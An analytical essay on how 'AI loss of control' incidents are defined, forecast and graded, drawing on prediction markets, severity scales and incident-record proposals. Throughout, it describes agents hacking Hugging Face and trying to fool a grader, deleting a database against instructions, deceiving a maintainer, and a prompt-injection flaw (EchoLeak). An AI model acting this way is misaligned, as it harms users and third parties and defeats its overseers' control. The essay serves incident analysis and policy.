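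Calculating an incident rate requires counting the runs without incidents too. This was possible for two of the summer's investigations, because Anthropic and the British institute both reported how many runs they had checked. The institute's rate was almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the institute counted milder behaviour and had deliberately given its agents internet access. If either organisation repeated its own count every few months, with the same counting rule and similar tests, it could at least tell whether its results were getting better or worse.

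## How does the definition change a forecast?

People who write forecasting questions start with a phrase such as "loss of control" and add a deadline and resolution criteria. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a share that pays one unit if the answer is yes implies a 25% chance when it sells for a quarter of a unit. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one, without trading. On both sites, the forecast is the probability that the question will resolve yes, which may differ from the probability of the event in its headline.

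The Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* was a market on that prediction and would resolve according to Toews's own later judgment. The price stood at 40%, and one trader offered to bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and didn't rely on Toews's judgment.

### What the fine print leaves out

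The Manifold market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million of damage in 2026 to resolve yes. Its criteria, which an AI wrote, cover a system that operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. They exclude misuse by humans and any system operating as designed. The criteria therefore both include and exclude an agent designed to evade oversight. The market probability was 22% in April 2026 and 25% in May.

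The criteria in that market don't require the AI to be able to establish itself permanently on unsecured servers, though one trader found it hard to imagine such a costly incident otherwise. An agent that erased a large bank's records, as one erased PocketOS's, could do $100 million of damage without copying itself anywhere.

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* sets a much lower threshold. It counts any leading AI that causes or attempts significant harm, provided nobody trained it to cause harm, and its creator planned to interpret "attempts" liberally. A chatbot that began advising people not to install security updates would count. An AI that broke out of a real sandbox after a graduate student deliberately trained it to break out of toy ones would not, because the creator wanted to know about AIs that spontaneously develop harmful goals, not ones that turn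 out more capable than intended. The market stood at 89% in July 2025. Some of the gap between 89% and 25% must come from the longer deadline, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* concerns a million deaths. It excludes deaths that result from human decisions, as in war, and incidents whose risks the operators knew about and ignored. The operators must also have been unable to reasonably predict what the AI did. This condition is odd because researchers keep predicting this kind of disaster. If an AI killed a million people after its developer had published a report on exactly that danger, the market might not count the deaths. Its eight traders put the chance of a qualifying disaster before 2100 at 78%, but this is weak evidence, and they may have based their forecasts on the title rather than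 the detailed criteria.

A similar Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause*, had thresholds from 100 to a million deaths before 2050. In December 2024 it was still waiting for a moderator's approval and had no forecasts. Its headline requires the system to be both "rogue" and "acting autonomously", so the author presumably thought that one didn't imply the other.

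Other questions require no deaths or financial damage. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks when an AI will get into systems outside its designated environment. An older Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, asks whether an AI will be reported to have done so "independently" before 2033. Its background text explains "independently" as without human guidance. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 95% chance in October 2024, and Manifold traders gave their copy 88% in April 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which had a deadline at the end of 2024, stood at 5% and resolved no.

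Manifold's market *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* uses a question written by the Forecasting Research Institute. It resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $5 million, after it has shown one of seven "power-seeking behaviors", such as autonomously opening a bank account, manipulating people or hacking. AI experts in one of the institute's studies had found this question among the most informative about catastrophic risk. The market's probability was 66% in May 2025.

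Forecasting questions differ on whether they count an AI that someone releases deliberately. The $100 million market would exclude an agent that did the harm its operator designed and released it to do. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* could include the same agent, because the question's creator ruled that an event counts even if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and the AI only works out how. Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware* covers both a virus that a malicious person builds around a neural network and an AI that spreads to gain computing power or avoid shutdown. Both can happen "against user intent" because the "user" is the person whose machine the AI has just reached.

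### Did the events of 2026 settle any of these?

It is unclear whether either site has resolved any of the open questions since July 2026. But readers can check the Hugging Face intrusion against each question's criteria, and the answers differ even between questions with similar headlines.

The Metaculus access question is the easiest case. In July 2025, its 14 forecasters had a median date of 10 July 2028 and gave a 25% chance that the event would happen before 30 January 2027. OpenAI's agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July 2026, two years before the median date, which counts as unauthorised access to an outside system on the question's headline wording. The miss doesn't prove much about the forecasters, since events with less than a 25% chance do happen. Their median was also unstable. A list beside Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT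 be first reported* (2023) shows that it was 6 June 2029 in June 2025. With 14 forecasters, a few changes of mind could account for the shift.

The Auto-GPT question shows how long a vague question can stay open. The median forecast for the first report of someone using such an agent to do "significant real-world harm" was May 2024, but the question was still unresolved in June 2025.

The question about independent access before 2033 depends on what people report, and the evidence matches it almost perfectly. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes the July attack as technology acting on its own, "without human guidance". A trader could still object that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face.

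The Forecasting Research Institute's question probably resolves yes too. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million, and the company locked it away after it had taken part in the hacking. But the question's headline is about a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, while the criteria require only that the shutdown come after one of the listed behaviours. Hacking to get a passing score is a poor example of power-seeking, so a yes on this evidence would reveal less about catastrophic risk than the experts hoped when they chose the question.

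The 2029 market arguably resolves yes, since one of its author's examples is a chatbot that in effect hacks its way out of the servers it runs on, though the remark about spontaneous harmful goals could support a no. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the episode a misaligned AI going rogue. He also cites Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. A market that used Hammond's definition would not resolve yes on the July attack, because the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers.

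Whether the $100 million market resolves yes depends on which losses count. Repairs at the two companies probably cost far less than that, but a delay to OpenAI's largest planned training run might cost that much. Traders would then have to argue about whether the delay, a precaution OpenAI chose to take, is damage "directly attributable" to its agents.

Nobody died in the attack, so it doesn't affect either question about deaths. If people had died, there would have been arguments for not counting them under the million-deaths market's exclusion for known risks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued, the day after OpenAI's announcement, that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect models capable of such an attack, though it addressed only the models' ability to carry out an attack, not how likely they were to attempt one. California's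 lawsuit goes further and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

| Question | Forecast before July 2026 | Does the July intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, $100 million of damage in 2026 | 25% (May 2026) | Only if the delay to training counts as damage and cost enough |
| Manifold, public "rogue AI" incident by 2029 | 89% (July 2025) | Arguably |
| Manifold, a million deaths | 78% before 2100 (undated) | No |
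| Metaculus, rogue-AI deaths before 2050 | None (December 2024) | No |
| Metaculus, access to outside systems | Median of July 2028 (July 2025) | Yes, on the headline wording |
| Manifold, "independent" access before 2033 | 88% (April 2025) | Almost certainly |
| Manifold, shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 66% (May 2025) | Probably |

### An invented example

Made-up numbers make the effect of a definition easier to see. Suppose that agents escape without authorisation at an average rate of 0.1 a year, and that operators deliberately release agents they can't recall at an average of 0.5 a year. A forecast question with a narrow definition covers only the escapes, while one with a wide definition covers both.

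If events happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. This follows from dividing the year into n short periods, each with a chance of λ/n of containing an event. The chance that no period contains an event is (1 − λ/n)^n, which gets closer to e^(−λ) as the periods get shorter. Subtracting e^(−λ) from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

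Under the narrow definition, the answer is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Under the wide definition the two rates add up to 0.6, and the answer is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. Two forecasters could agree completely about what the coming year will be like and still publish 10% and 45%. (Rates can be added in this way, but probabilities can't. Adding the chance of an escape to the chance of a release gives 49%, because it counts the years with both events twice.)

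The deadline also matters. Over ten years, the narrow question has a 63% chance of resolving yes and the wide one more than 99%, so the wide question is hardly worth asking with a deadline that long.

Adding a harm threshold to the definition lowers the rate of qualifying events. If only one event in 50 did at least $100 million of damage, the rate under the wide definition would fall from 0.6 to 0.012 a year, and the chance of at least one qualifying event within a year would fall to about 1%.

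It is doubtful that AI escapes are independent. Several may have a common cause, such as a single model running in many places. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for instance, took unsanctioned actions in tests by both Anthropic and the British government. If escapes always came in batches of five, an average of 0.1 a year would mean one batch every 50 years, and the chance of any escape in a given year would fall from 10% to about 2%. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady, because people are running more agents each year.

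### Why an estimate of AI catastrophe is not an estimate of rogue AI

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI concern catastrophe in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, while the AI experts' was 12%.

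That threshold specifies how many people die, but not who or what is in control. A terrorist's AI-designed virus could reach it, and so could an AI that nobody can stop. An expert who says 12% might believe that nearly all the danger comes from terrorists, or nearly all of it from escaped AI. Because the 12% covers both kinds of catastrophe, it is an upper limit on the chance of a rogue-AI catastrophe of that size, but it gives no minimum. It also puts no limit on the chance of smaller events such as the July intrusion, which wouldn't meet the threshold.

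If the experts' figure rose to 15% next year, the cause might be better AI tools for designing viruses. A reader who took the figure as a forecast about rogue AI would instead conclude that agents had become harder to control.

Some estimates do isolate a cause. Hadshar compares the tournament's figures with one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four conditions, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He gave a 65% chance that AI systems capable of seeking power will become feasible by 2070, 80% that people will have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some will then seek power with serious effects, such as $1 trillion of damage, because of problems with their objectives. The product, about 14%, is higher than the tournament experts'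 12%, but the two figures are hardly comparable because Carlsmith's has an earlier deadline, a narrower cause and a much lower harm threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, distinguishes between catastrophes from any source and those "directly caused by AI". This helps, but people could still disagree about whether the second category includes an attack that an AI plans and carries out on a person's orders.

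MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which 272 experts rated different dangers separately, so misuse in weapons or cyberattacks was distinct from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. This sounds far more alarming than the tournament's results partly because the survey defined catastrophe more broadly. Its definition included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, while the tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The 18 probabilities also can't be added together, because a single disaster might belong to several categories.

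### The case for loose wording

Precise criteria can produce absurd results. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would test a missile. North Korea did, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. Gil calls such questions misaligned, because their criteria are clear but miss what the person asking cared about. Ambiguous questions, by contrast, have criteria that allow competing readings. Gil thinks some ambiguity can help where misalignment is likely, because a trusted judge can follow the spirit of the question.

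Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* makes a similar case with an analogy from accounting. American accounting standards try to settle details in advance, while international ones rely more on principles that people interpret when a case comes up. Manheim thinks forecasters choose the American approach too readily. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* adds that the more precisely an author tries to specify the criteria, the more likely those criteria are to diverge from the question's headline.

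Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives a recent example, a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, but the market resolved no because its rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory. Scott Alexander notes that prediction market staff obsess over their criteria and still can't describe every possible outcome beforehand. The same problem applies strongly to AI, since someone writing criteria in 2023 is unlikely to have thought of hundreds of agents passing notes through a software service to cheat on tests that nobody could pass.

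The main objection is that forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is still harmful* compares a loosely worded market to a security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's shares and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. If the price drops, nobody can tell which of the two caused it. After Venezuela's 2024 election, for example, the government declared that Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that he had lost. Polymarket, which had taken about $6 million in bets, resolved its market in favour of the opposition candidate, while Metaculus resolved its own in favour of Maduro.

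A commenter replied that it is tolerable for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, because traders can allow for it in the price. That may be true of markets in general, but questions about AI seem to be more ambiguous. Pfau, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a third of those on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold are ambiguous enough to shift his own estimate by more than 10%. He gives the example of a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked about AI systems that can avoid deactivation "in the wild". This could mean an AI that rents space from several cloud providers and replaces any copy that someone turns off, or one that can infiltrate secured private computing clusters. Pfau thinks this ambiguity could explain up to a tenfold difference between forecasts.

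Traders and market creators can also disagree about which cases are ambiguous. In the $1 billion market, the creator planned to cancel the result for any year with only borderline events. A trader objected that this would take back profits people had already made, and suggested a partial payout for in-between cases, such as an accident caused by people failing to check on an AI as their contract requires. The creator answered that this example was clearly a yes.

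Ambiguous definitions distort forecasts of rare events the most. Suppose the true chance of a severe loss of control is 1%, and there is a further 5% chance that the judge will say yes to something much milder. The market price of "yes" should then be about 6%, and most of that comes from the chance of a lenient ruling. The same 5% would matter much less if the event itself had an even chance of happening.

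The best compromise is probably to settle the known hard cases in writing and leave only unexpected ones to a judge. Authors have known about many of these cases since 2026, so they can specify whether a test counts, whether an agent that someone released on purpose counts, and whether a developer's own warnings rule an event out.

They can also avoid the disputed words entirely. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm*, written after the July incident, concerns only whether the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights. In September 2026, its 14 forecasters gave this a 7% chance. But the question would resolve as no if the agents took weights and nobody confirmed it. Neither outcome would help much in estimating how likely the next escape is.

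## Would graded scales or separately recorded facts work better than one label?

A yes-or-no label either puts the nine-second deletion at PocketOS in the same category as an AI takeover or leaves it out. Graded scales avoid this by ranking events from mild to catastrophic. Databases could also record the main facts about each event separately, so that a lawyer, a forecaster and a safety researcher can each apply their own definition to the same record.

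### Three degrees of harm

Stix and colleagues built their three-degree scale from the 12 loss-of-control scenarios they found concrete enough to estimate a cost for. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example through extinction.

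They placed each scenario on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI and any damaging process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a line of falling dominoes halfway, without having to stand the fallen ones back up. Persistence is therefore narrower than recoverability, because it excludes repair. Harm that is stopped within a minute has low persistence even if the repairs take a year.

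The scenarios rarely gave figures for either quantity, so Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both. Their reasoning is that disasters usually cost more if they affect more people or last longer, and they cite research on power cuts, heatwaves and recessions to support this. They matched half of the scenarios to existing cost estimates and made rough calculations for the rest. They then converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

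score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds only about 7 points. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. With that lower threshold, an event that cost $500 million would be too expensive to count as a Deviation.

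Eight of the scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none were Deviations. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't normally use "loss of control" for Deviations, and Stix and colleagues reserve the term for the Bounded and Strict degrees. Their examples of Deviations are two real events from 2025. A coding agent wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. By this standard, the PocketOS deletion is a Deviation, and the Hugging Face intrusion almost certainly is too.

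Stix and colleagues admit that their boundaries are inexact and that cost may not be the best measure. They suggest that other researchers could measure effects on health or wellbeing. They also acknowledge that a mild event can grow into a severe one, and that people may not be able to tell when they lost control.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which matters more than they suggest. The scenarios said so little about persistence that the researchers used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph effectively has only one dimension. It cannot show an event that is harmless but impossible to stop, such as an agent that publishes a poem every morning from sealed hardware.

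### Six levels of warning

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale is based mainly on behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching threat. Their scale uses seven such signs, called indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong objective) and drift (a gradual decline in a model's good behaviour). The level depends on where these indicators have appeared and how many have appeared together.

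- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of the signs.
- **Level 1:** they have appeared only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** there have been isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, two or more signs appear in the same system, or the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
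- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more signs appear in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred. Systems may also be able to operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms.
- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is large-scale harm. An AI system may also have pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread through critical infrastructure.

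In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. On 6 August, IST placed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at Level 2. Its two main reasons were that the behaviour had reached real systems instead of staying inside tests, and that all the cases showed the same sign, unauthorised resource acquisition. IST also thought that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, or to look as if they had, rather than pursuing any broader goal.

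IST's Level 2 rating is lower than the scale's wording suggests. IST found two signs in the Hugging Face intrusion, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and two signs in the same system are enough for Level 3. It found three in the AISI case, where an agent also used deception and manipulation against a software maintainer. The description of Level 4 includes three signs in a single case, but its punctuation leaves it unclear whether an event must meet every condition. Because the summer's incidents were hardly widespread, IST had some reason not to choose Level 4, but it is harder to see why it didn't choose Level 3.

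IST may have been lenient because the agents were all being tested with some safety filters switched off. But it also wrote that the behaviour had appeared "in deployment, not just in testing". Its assessment came 20 days before METR published evidence that the July agents had tried to fool their grader, which could count as strategic concealment.

The scale also mixes the general level of danger with the seriousness of a single event. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as a model Britain's terrorism threat levels, which describe the danger to a country, not the seriousness of a particular bomb. Their levels refer sometimes to the general situation ("widespread production incidents") and sometimes to a single case, so an event's level can depend on what other agents have been doing. The PocketOS deletion would be at Level 2 if it were the first of its kind, but at Level 3 if it were the tenth.

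### A scheme for emergency responders

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classifies events by the response they require. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition but separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan for regaining control in the first kind of case. They can only prevent the second, by making it harder for an AI to seize infrastructure.

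He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons, such as becoming too dependent on AI or having many agents interact faster than anyone can follow. Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher recommends that governments tighten restrictions step by step and keep each one in place until they have verified that the AI is contained. For accidents, which tend to end once somebody disconnects the systems involved, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash.

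The third level of the scheme matches the response to the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down parts of a network. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as the power supply, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A government would need extremely good evidence before taking Class 2 measures.

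Gruetzemacher has separate names for the mildest cases. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown or tries to preserve itself but is weak enough to contain easily. In a "sub-LOC" case, oversight has deteriorated but people still have a straightforward way to regain full control. The Hugging Face intrusion is probably one or the other, depending on whether trying to fool a grader counts as intentionally undermining human control.

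An agent that someone releases on purpose doesn't fit the scheme well. If it does what its operator asked, it is not an adversary, but it wasn't released by accident either. A responder would still have to choose between escalation and a circuit breaker, probably by guessing how the agent would react.

The line between costly and impossible also depends on how well prepared people are. Gruetzemacher wants engineers to move cases from impossible to costly, for instance by giving power plants physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate. That is a sensible policy aim, but two identical escapes could get different grades if a country installed the controls after the first one. A cataloguer looking for trends would then have to work out whether a change in grades came from the AI systems or from the new controls.

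### What the scales get wrong

A scale based on harm can give a low score to a harmless event that reveals a dangerous ability. AISI found no evidence that its agents had harmed anyone, so a formula based on cost would score that case close to zero. Yet according to Scientific American, the institute reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and found the activity more severe than it had expected. IST considered this the most worrying of the summer's incidents. An accounting agent that misplaced a decimal point and cost a bank $2 billion would score 63, just above the boundary for Bounded loss of control, even though the error would reveal nothing new about what AI can do.

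Scales of behaviour have the opposite problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, because the assistant completes the code but misses the aim of making it secure. They cite a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too, and people can still stop the assistants. The flaws are common in ordinary use and follow a consistent pattern, so they seem to fit Level 3. On that reading, a familiar software defect ranks above the break-in at Hugging Face.

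Grading was partly meant to prevent false alarms, or "crying wolf", which Stix and colleagues warn against. But they also accept that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", early signs of something much worse, so leaving out all minor events would lose those signs too.

A scale can in principle keep the warnings without exaggerating them, much as a weather service can issue a yellow warning for wind without telling anyone to evacuate, but only if the public pays attention to the grade. A headline about loss of control at Level 2 might cause as much alarm as one with no number. The three degrees also don't help anyone identify incidents that give early warning of worse ones, because a Deviation that reveals a new ability does no more harm than one that doesn't.

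One could use two scales, one for harm and one for behaviour. METR already scores its agents' overreach and deception without considering how much damage they did. With two scales, the accounting error would score high for harm and low for behaviour, and the AISI case would score the reverse. One would need a third scale to record whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

### What investigators need to record

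Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a fuller record in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide the causes of agent failures into three groups. The first covers how a developer built the system, including its training data. The second covers the agent's circumstances, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The third covers errors the agent makes while observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

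To distinguish these causes, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs:** the prompts, what the agent read, its written reasoning, what it did and when.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version, its settings, recent changes and, for serious incidents, a way to rerun the model.
- **Tool information:** what each tool let the agent do, how the agent gained access to it and what errors occurred.

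Ezell and his co-authors illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices didn't explain why Copilot had obeyed. It might have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge from the notices whether the fix was good enough.

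This record would settle many of the disputes about authorisation and assigned aims. The prompts show what the operator asked for, and the tool information shows whether the user or developer supplied the agent's login details or the agent obtained them itself. The record is less helpful on recall, because the list has no specific entry for who could have stopped the agent or whether that person knew there was a reason to.

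*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling that gap by proposing eight criteria for deciding whether a government should alert other countries to an AI incident. An incident goes straight to international escalation, even if nobody has been hurt, when an AI helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone takes a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

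They also divide recoverability into four parts: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society. This is useful because a single answer about whether the damage was reversible would miss a partial recovery. In July, for example, the two companies restored control and repaired their systems, but could not make the copied code private again.

Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it early and don't need it to decide whether other countries should know. The World Health Organization's rules similarly apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, including MJ Rathbun's attack on the software engineer. They rated that attack an alert, the middle of three possible outcomes, even though nobody knew who the operator was.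 Ten incidents are too few to show that the method is reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that other people might have rated the incidents differently.

### Five events under four definitions

The table below records five facts about each of five events, then applies four definitions to them. The last two columns cover the hypothetical flood-appeal agent that nobody can call back, before and after it starts committing fraud.

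| | Hugging Face intrusion | PocketOS deletion | AISI test | Flood-appeal agent, January | Flood-appeal agent, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | OpenAI allowed the test; nobody allowed the break-in | The company allowed the work but forbade the deletion | AISI allowed internet use; nobody allowed the deception | The operator allowed it; developer's position unknown | The operator allowed the release; unknown whether she allowed lying |
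| **Assigned aim** | Mostly kept | Apparently kept | Kept | Kept | Apparently kept |
| **Recall** | Available, but OpenAI did not know it was needed | Presumably available, but nine seconds was too short | Available and used | None | None |
| **Recoverability** | Control regained at high cost; the copying was permanent | Control presumably easy to regain; fate of the data unknown | Control regained quickly | Unknown | Unknown |
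| **Harm** | Break-in and copied code; no injuries | Live database and backups erased | None known | None | Donors defrauded |
| **Bengio and colleagues (2026):** outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| **METR (2024):** no person or organisation controls the agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Tkeshelashvili and colleagues:** breaches its constraints, and the operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the results | Arguable | Only if the data was lost for good | No | No | Only if it broke its instructions |
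| **Hawley and Blumenthal's bill:** any of several kinds of disobedience or evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it went beyond what the operator intended |

METR's definition and the Senate bill give opposite answers for the first four events. The bill includes the three agents that overstepped their authorisation, but METR's definition excludes them because their operators could stop them. METR's definition includes the January agent, which nobody can stop, but the bill excludes it because it is doing as it was told. Two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about all four events if one considered whether the agent could be stopped and the other whether it was authorised to act as it did.

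The agent's move from honest appeals to fraud makes no difference under METR's definition or that of Bengio and colleagues, since neither depends on what the agent does with its freedom. California's reporting category for loss of control would exclude all five events, because none caused death or injury.

Recording which facts are unknown also helps an investigator see what to look for, which a database entry of "unclear" would not. Whether the June agent counts under two of the definitions depends on what its operator told it about lying, so an investigator would know to look for the instructions. Whether it counts under Bengio and colleagues' definition depends on how hard it would be to cut off its money or power.

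Some of the entries still leave out too much detail. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that AISI's agents didn't have to escape from anything, because they could already access more than they were authorised to. OpenAI's agents had to break through the barriers around them. The table records both as unauthorised, but the first problem calls for narrower permissions and the second for stronger barriers. A good record would have room for a sentence of explanation as well as a yes or no.

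Recording facts separately also suits readers with different interests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they propose a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A security engineer could learn a lot from the rows on authorisation and recall without taking a side in that debate.

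### Secrecy, effort and the need for a line

The facts in the table are often secret. Developers have most of the logs, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers also have the least incentive to report what they find. Outsiders who could assess the harm may not know that an AI was involved.

Ezell and his colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that companies publish redacted logs and keep complete ones for investigators. But logs contain private information and cost money to store, so companies delete them. As of 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. One of the incidents Anthropic found in its own tests in July 2026 had happened in April. If a customer had run that agent under the 30-day default, the log would probably have been deleted before anyone looked.

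Even a company willing to share everything can report only what it notices. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. A record with many unknowns may therefore reflect the company's monitoring more than its agents' behavior. Such a record is still useful as long as readers don't assume that a blank means "no".

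Filling in more fields also takes more work. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, four of them for details about the person submitting the report and their sources. Agarwal and Nene found that neither of the two main public databases had a field for severity or cause. But none of their own fields covers authorisation, recall or recoverability, so an editor could complete the whole form without recording whether anyone could stop the agent. Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible factors and kept only the few that would affect a decision, which is probably the better approach. Recording five facts would be manageable for the 80 or so incidents that California attributes to OpenAI, but a waste of time for minor errors such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

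People will disagree about these facts as well. Reasonable readers could argue about whether the July agents "mostly" kept to their aim, just as the two MIT raters disagreed about severity. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, list loss of control among the areas where definitions are weakest, and their own trigger depends on knowing when a developer has lost control. Recording facts separately doesn't end such arguments, but someone who disputes the entry for the aim can still use the one for recall.

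The most serious objection is that a law needs a cutoff, because a company has to know whether it must file a report. A legislator who adopted IST's graded levels would still have to decide whether the duty to report begins at Level 2 or Level 3. But the cutoff doesn't have to depend on the phrase "loss of control". The European Union's rules for financial firms use several measurable thresholds for computer failures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

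*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would define reportable events separately for each system. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would have to write a "national security case" containing claims about its safety. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of those claims. If a company had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet from a sandbox, it would have to report the first agent that did, whatever the agent's motives and whether or not it caused harm. Developers could reduce what they had to report by claiming very little, so the government would have to reject inadequate cases.

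Wherever legislators set the threshold, they will need information about events both above and below it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on expert discussions, describes thresholds and incident records as interconnected, since records supply the evidence for refining and enforcing thresholds. Under California's injury requirement, for example, legislators can't tell from companies' loss-of-control reports how many cases without injuries go unreported.
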